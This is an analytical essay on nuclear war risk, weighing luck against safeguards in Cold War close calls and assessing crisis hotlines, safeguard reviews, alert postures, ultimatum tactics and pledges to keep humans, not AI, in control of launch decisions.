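Nuclear weapons have not been used in war for eighty-one years, which could be because governments control them well or have been lucky. Avoiding a launch counts as luck if it depended on something nobody had arranged.

Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents in the American nuclear forces, that luck helped keep those accidents from escalating. He wrote that mistakes are bound to happen in organisations that run complicated, fast-moving systems, that extra safeguards can cause failures of their own, and that officers who fear blame hide mistakes instead of learning from them. On 25 October 1962 a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the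 runway to stop them.

The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials underestimate the role of luck, which makes them overconfident about managing a nuclear crisis. *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (Messmer, Cournoyer et al., 2023) draws on his work and describes the Cuban crisis as a case of such overconfidence on both sides. Luck played a part on the submarine B-59, where a signalling officer happened to block the ladder.

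Others reply that the safeguards worked. In 2017 the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the famous close calls and concluded that most were much less close than people say. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 fit that reading, because other sensors or command centres could catch each error before a launch. On this view, governments have several layers of protection because a single layer often fails.

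The fact that no close call has led to nuclear war cannot settle the argument over how likely a launch is. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been thirteen serious close calls. If each had a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them was 51 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it was 99 per cent. Survival is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so it is weak evidence on a question this important.

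Barrett and colleagues applied a similar test to the yearly risk and calculated that 37 years without an accidental war between the two powers rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an average yearly chance above 8 per cent. The same test on the 81 years since 1945 rules out anything above about 3.6 per cent, which excludes none of the estimates in the table.

A deeper difficulty is that we can study only a history in which the catastrophe did not happen. Suppose a thousand worlds each ran a 1 per cent risk every year from 1945. About 440 of them would reach 2026 without a nuclear war, and historians in all of those would see a record like ours. If a war would have left no historians, our survival is almost no evidence of how large the risk was. This applies much less to smaller wars. Historians would have survived a single strike in Korea or Kashmir, so the absence of any such strike is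 evidence of restraint.

Studying individual cases helps more than counting years without a launch, but it also has limits. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, compared the main theories of why states do not use nuclear weapons and concluded that each can partly explain Russia's restraint. Luck may also have contributed, since the Russian army escaped from Kherson and the condition in Woodward's account never arose. Safeguards seem to have stopped most errors, but in a few cases, mainly in October 1962, avoiding a launch also took luck.

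### What forecasters expect to work

No one has measured how much any safety measure reduces the chance of nuclear war. The best substitute is the survey by Williams and colleagues, which asked participants how much each of six measures would lower their estimate for 2045. The table shows the median answers for four of the measures and for all six together. The last two columns show the estimated chance that governments would adopt a measure if they had three years to decide.

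| Measure | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis line linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Every nuclear-armed state reviews its safeguards | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
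| All six measures | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

The other two were a ban on nuclear tests and a ban on making new material for bombs. For an expert whose estimate is 5 per cent, a 25 per cent cut would lower it only to 3.75 per cent.

### Avoiding a misreading

In 1962 a message between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. India and Pakistan have a line between their armies, and India says the ceasefire of May 2025 was arranged over it. Such lines work only if the other side answers, and when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Some participants in the forecasting survey doubted for this reason that a multilateral line would help, and others feared that a government might use it to spread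 false information.

Governments can also announce missile tests in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do so in 1988, and India and Pakistan in 2005. No agreement can give notice of an accidental launch, such as the cruise missile India fired in 2022, and the India-Pakistan agreement covers only ballistic missiles. A notice must also reach the officer watching the radar, and Norway's probably did not in 1995.

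Sharing warning data would reduce the risk further, because an officer who sees an apparent launch could check whether the other side's sensors had detected it too. The American and Russian presidents signed an agreement in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow for this purpose, but it never began work. It would have been least useful in a crisis, when the reassurance would have come from the suspected attacker.

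The earlier alarm calculation shows that, in a crisis, an officer's own second sensor can do far more than the opponent's denial to show that an alarm is false. When the chance of attack in a given hour was one in a thousand, an alarm meant a 91 per cent chance that the attack was real. If the other side then denies launching, the chance falls only to 90 per cent, assuming that an innocent government would always deny it and an attacker would do so nine times out of ten. If instead the second sensor detects nothing, and it would miss only one real attack in a hundred, the chance falls to 9 per cent.

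### Buying time

A government with more time to decide can wait for better evidence. Barrett and colleagues modelled two ways to provide that time. Each country could keep its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. Or, as Podvig had suggested, each could lower the alert level of its forces half of the time without revealing when, so that an opponent could never be sure of catching them unready.

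| Measure | Yearly risk now | If one side acts | If both sides act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines stay farther away | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lower alert half of the time | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The differences between the columns are more reliable than the figures, because they depend less on the guess about whether a leader would fire. But a submarine commander could secretly break the first agreement to prepare a surprise attack, and a side that learned to detect the other's low-alert periods would know when to strike. Barrett and colleagues say the effect on the risk of deliberate war needs study before anyone recommends either measure.

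Reviews of safeguards require less of governments, since each can examine its own warning systems and procedures without having to trust the others. Sceptics in the forecasting survey said that governments already do this, and that accidents are only a small part of the risk. Where one person has sole authority to launch, requiring a second person's consent would sometimes delay a reckless order, but 8 per cent of the experts thought this would increase the danger.

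A government could also wait longer before putting its nuclear forces on alert. Participants in the Carnegie workshops thought that if the opponent raised its alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance that it would do so before another 100 people had died. In theory, making the steps after first nuclear use less likely would reduce the risk more, but participants struggled to name practical ways to do this when the researchers asked. There have been enough early alerts for planners to study.

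### Ending an ultimatum

Nobody has published a forecast for the measures that apply after a government sets a deadline, so the case for them rests on past crises and arithmetic.

Extending a deadline gives the target time to get over its first angry reaction, but it also keeps the forces on both sides in contact. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, and that two more weeks would cut the chance of refusal from 50 to 20 per cent. The extension would then lower the risk at the deadline from 2.5 to 1 per cent. If the standoff itself carries a 0.1 per cent risk each day, two weeks would add about 1.4 percentage points and cancel almost all of the gain. If both sides pull their forces back and the daily risk drops to 0.02 per cent, the extension would add only 0.3 points. An extension should therefore come with a military pause, as Pakistan's proposed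 extension did in April 2026.

A mediator can suggest that pause and carry offers that neither side wants to make first. Messmer and colleagues, who consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries, recommend mediators and backup arrangements to guard against miscommunication. They also recommend the "premortem", in which advisers imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. Before an ultimatum, advisers would imagine that the target had refused and ask why. Some of the former officials warned that senior leaders often think they don't need such training.

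Private concessions, such as the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey, let a leader give something up without public embarrassment. But allies who discover a secret bargain may trust the next promise less, and later leaders may learn the wrong lesson from a crisis that seemed to end through toughness alone.

The promise to stop deserves as much attention as the threat. In the earlier arithmetic, a target compares the chance of attack if it refuses with the chance if it complies. Suppose a sender seems 3 per cent likely to attack after a refusal and 2.5 per cent likely after a concession. Raising the first figure to 5 per cent or cutting the second to 0.5 per cent would give the target the same extra reason to comply, but the first change makes war more likely and the second makes it less likely. The sender might cut the second figure by withdrawing some bombers as soon as the target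 takes its first step, or by making his promise in public, as Kennedy did over Cuba.

### What the pledges on human control cover

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bunn says that all nuclear-armed states have committed to this, but Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has not.

The American and Chinese statement is a political promise with no inspections, and it would be very hard to check what software runs inside another country's command system. It also applies only to the decision itself. In June 1980 people made every decision, but a faulty chip gave them the wrong numbers. An AI system that sorted satellite signals or drew up a president's list of possible strikes would leave a human in control but could still shape the choice, as the list of options did in Weiner's experiment.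 The joint limits in the forecasting survey were wider, since they included a ban on high-risk AI models throughout nuclear command and communications.

### Would safer crises make governments bolder?

If fear of escalation restrains governments, reducing the danger may encourage them to push harder. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* makes this argument, noting that deterrence depends on the risk that any nuclear use might grow into a holocaust. Two results described earlier support the argument. Powell found that a better missile defence can make a nuclear attack more likely, and Nalebuff's model implies that if danger grows more slowly, the crisis simply lasts longer.

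Whether this cancels the benefit depends on how much bolder governments become. Suppose that a crisis happens once every ten years with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, and that false alarms in calm times add another 0.1 per cent a year. The yearly risk is 0.2 per cent. If new safeguards halve both dangers, it falls to 0.1 per cent. With twice as many crises it would be 0.15 per cent, and crises would have to become three times as common to bring it back to 0.2. (These figures are illustrative too.)

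The objection also applies to some measures much more than others. A danger restrains a government only if its leaders know about it. Kennedy did not know about the short-range warheads in Cuba, and Khrushchev did not know about the wrong alarm in Wisconsin, so removing those dangers would not have weakened deterrence. A review of safeguards would mostly find dangers of this kind. The objection is serious for missile defences, or for an understanding that a nuclear war would stay small, because these change the danger that leaders do see.

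The people Williams and colleagues surveyed seem to have made a similar distinction. None of them expected the crisis line or the reviews to increase the risk, whereas 11 per cent of the superforecasters thought ending sole authority would, partly because it might make American threats less believable. These are opinions, and there is no clear historical test of them. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963 and no crisis as dangerous as Cuba since then, but they also remembered Cuba, which gave them reason to be careful.
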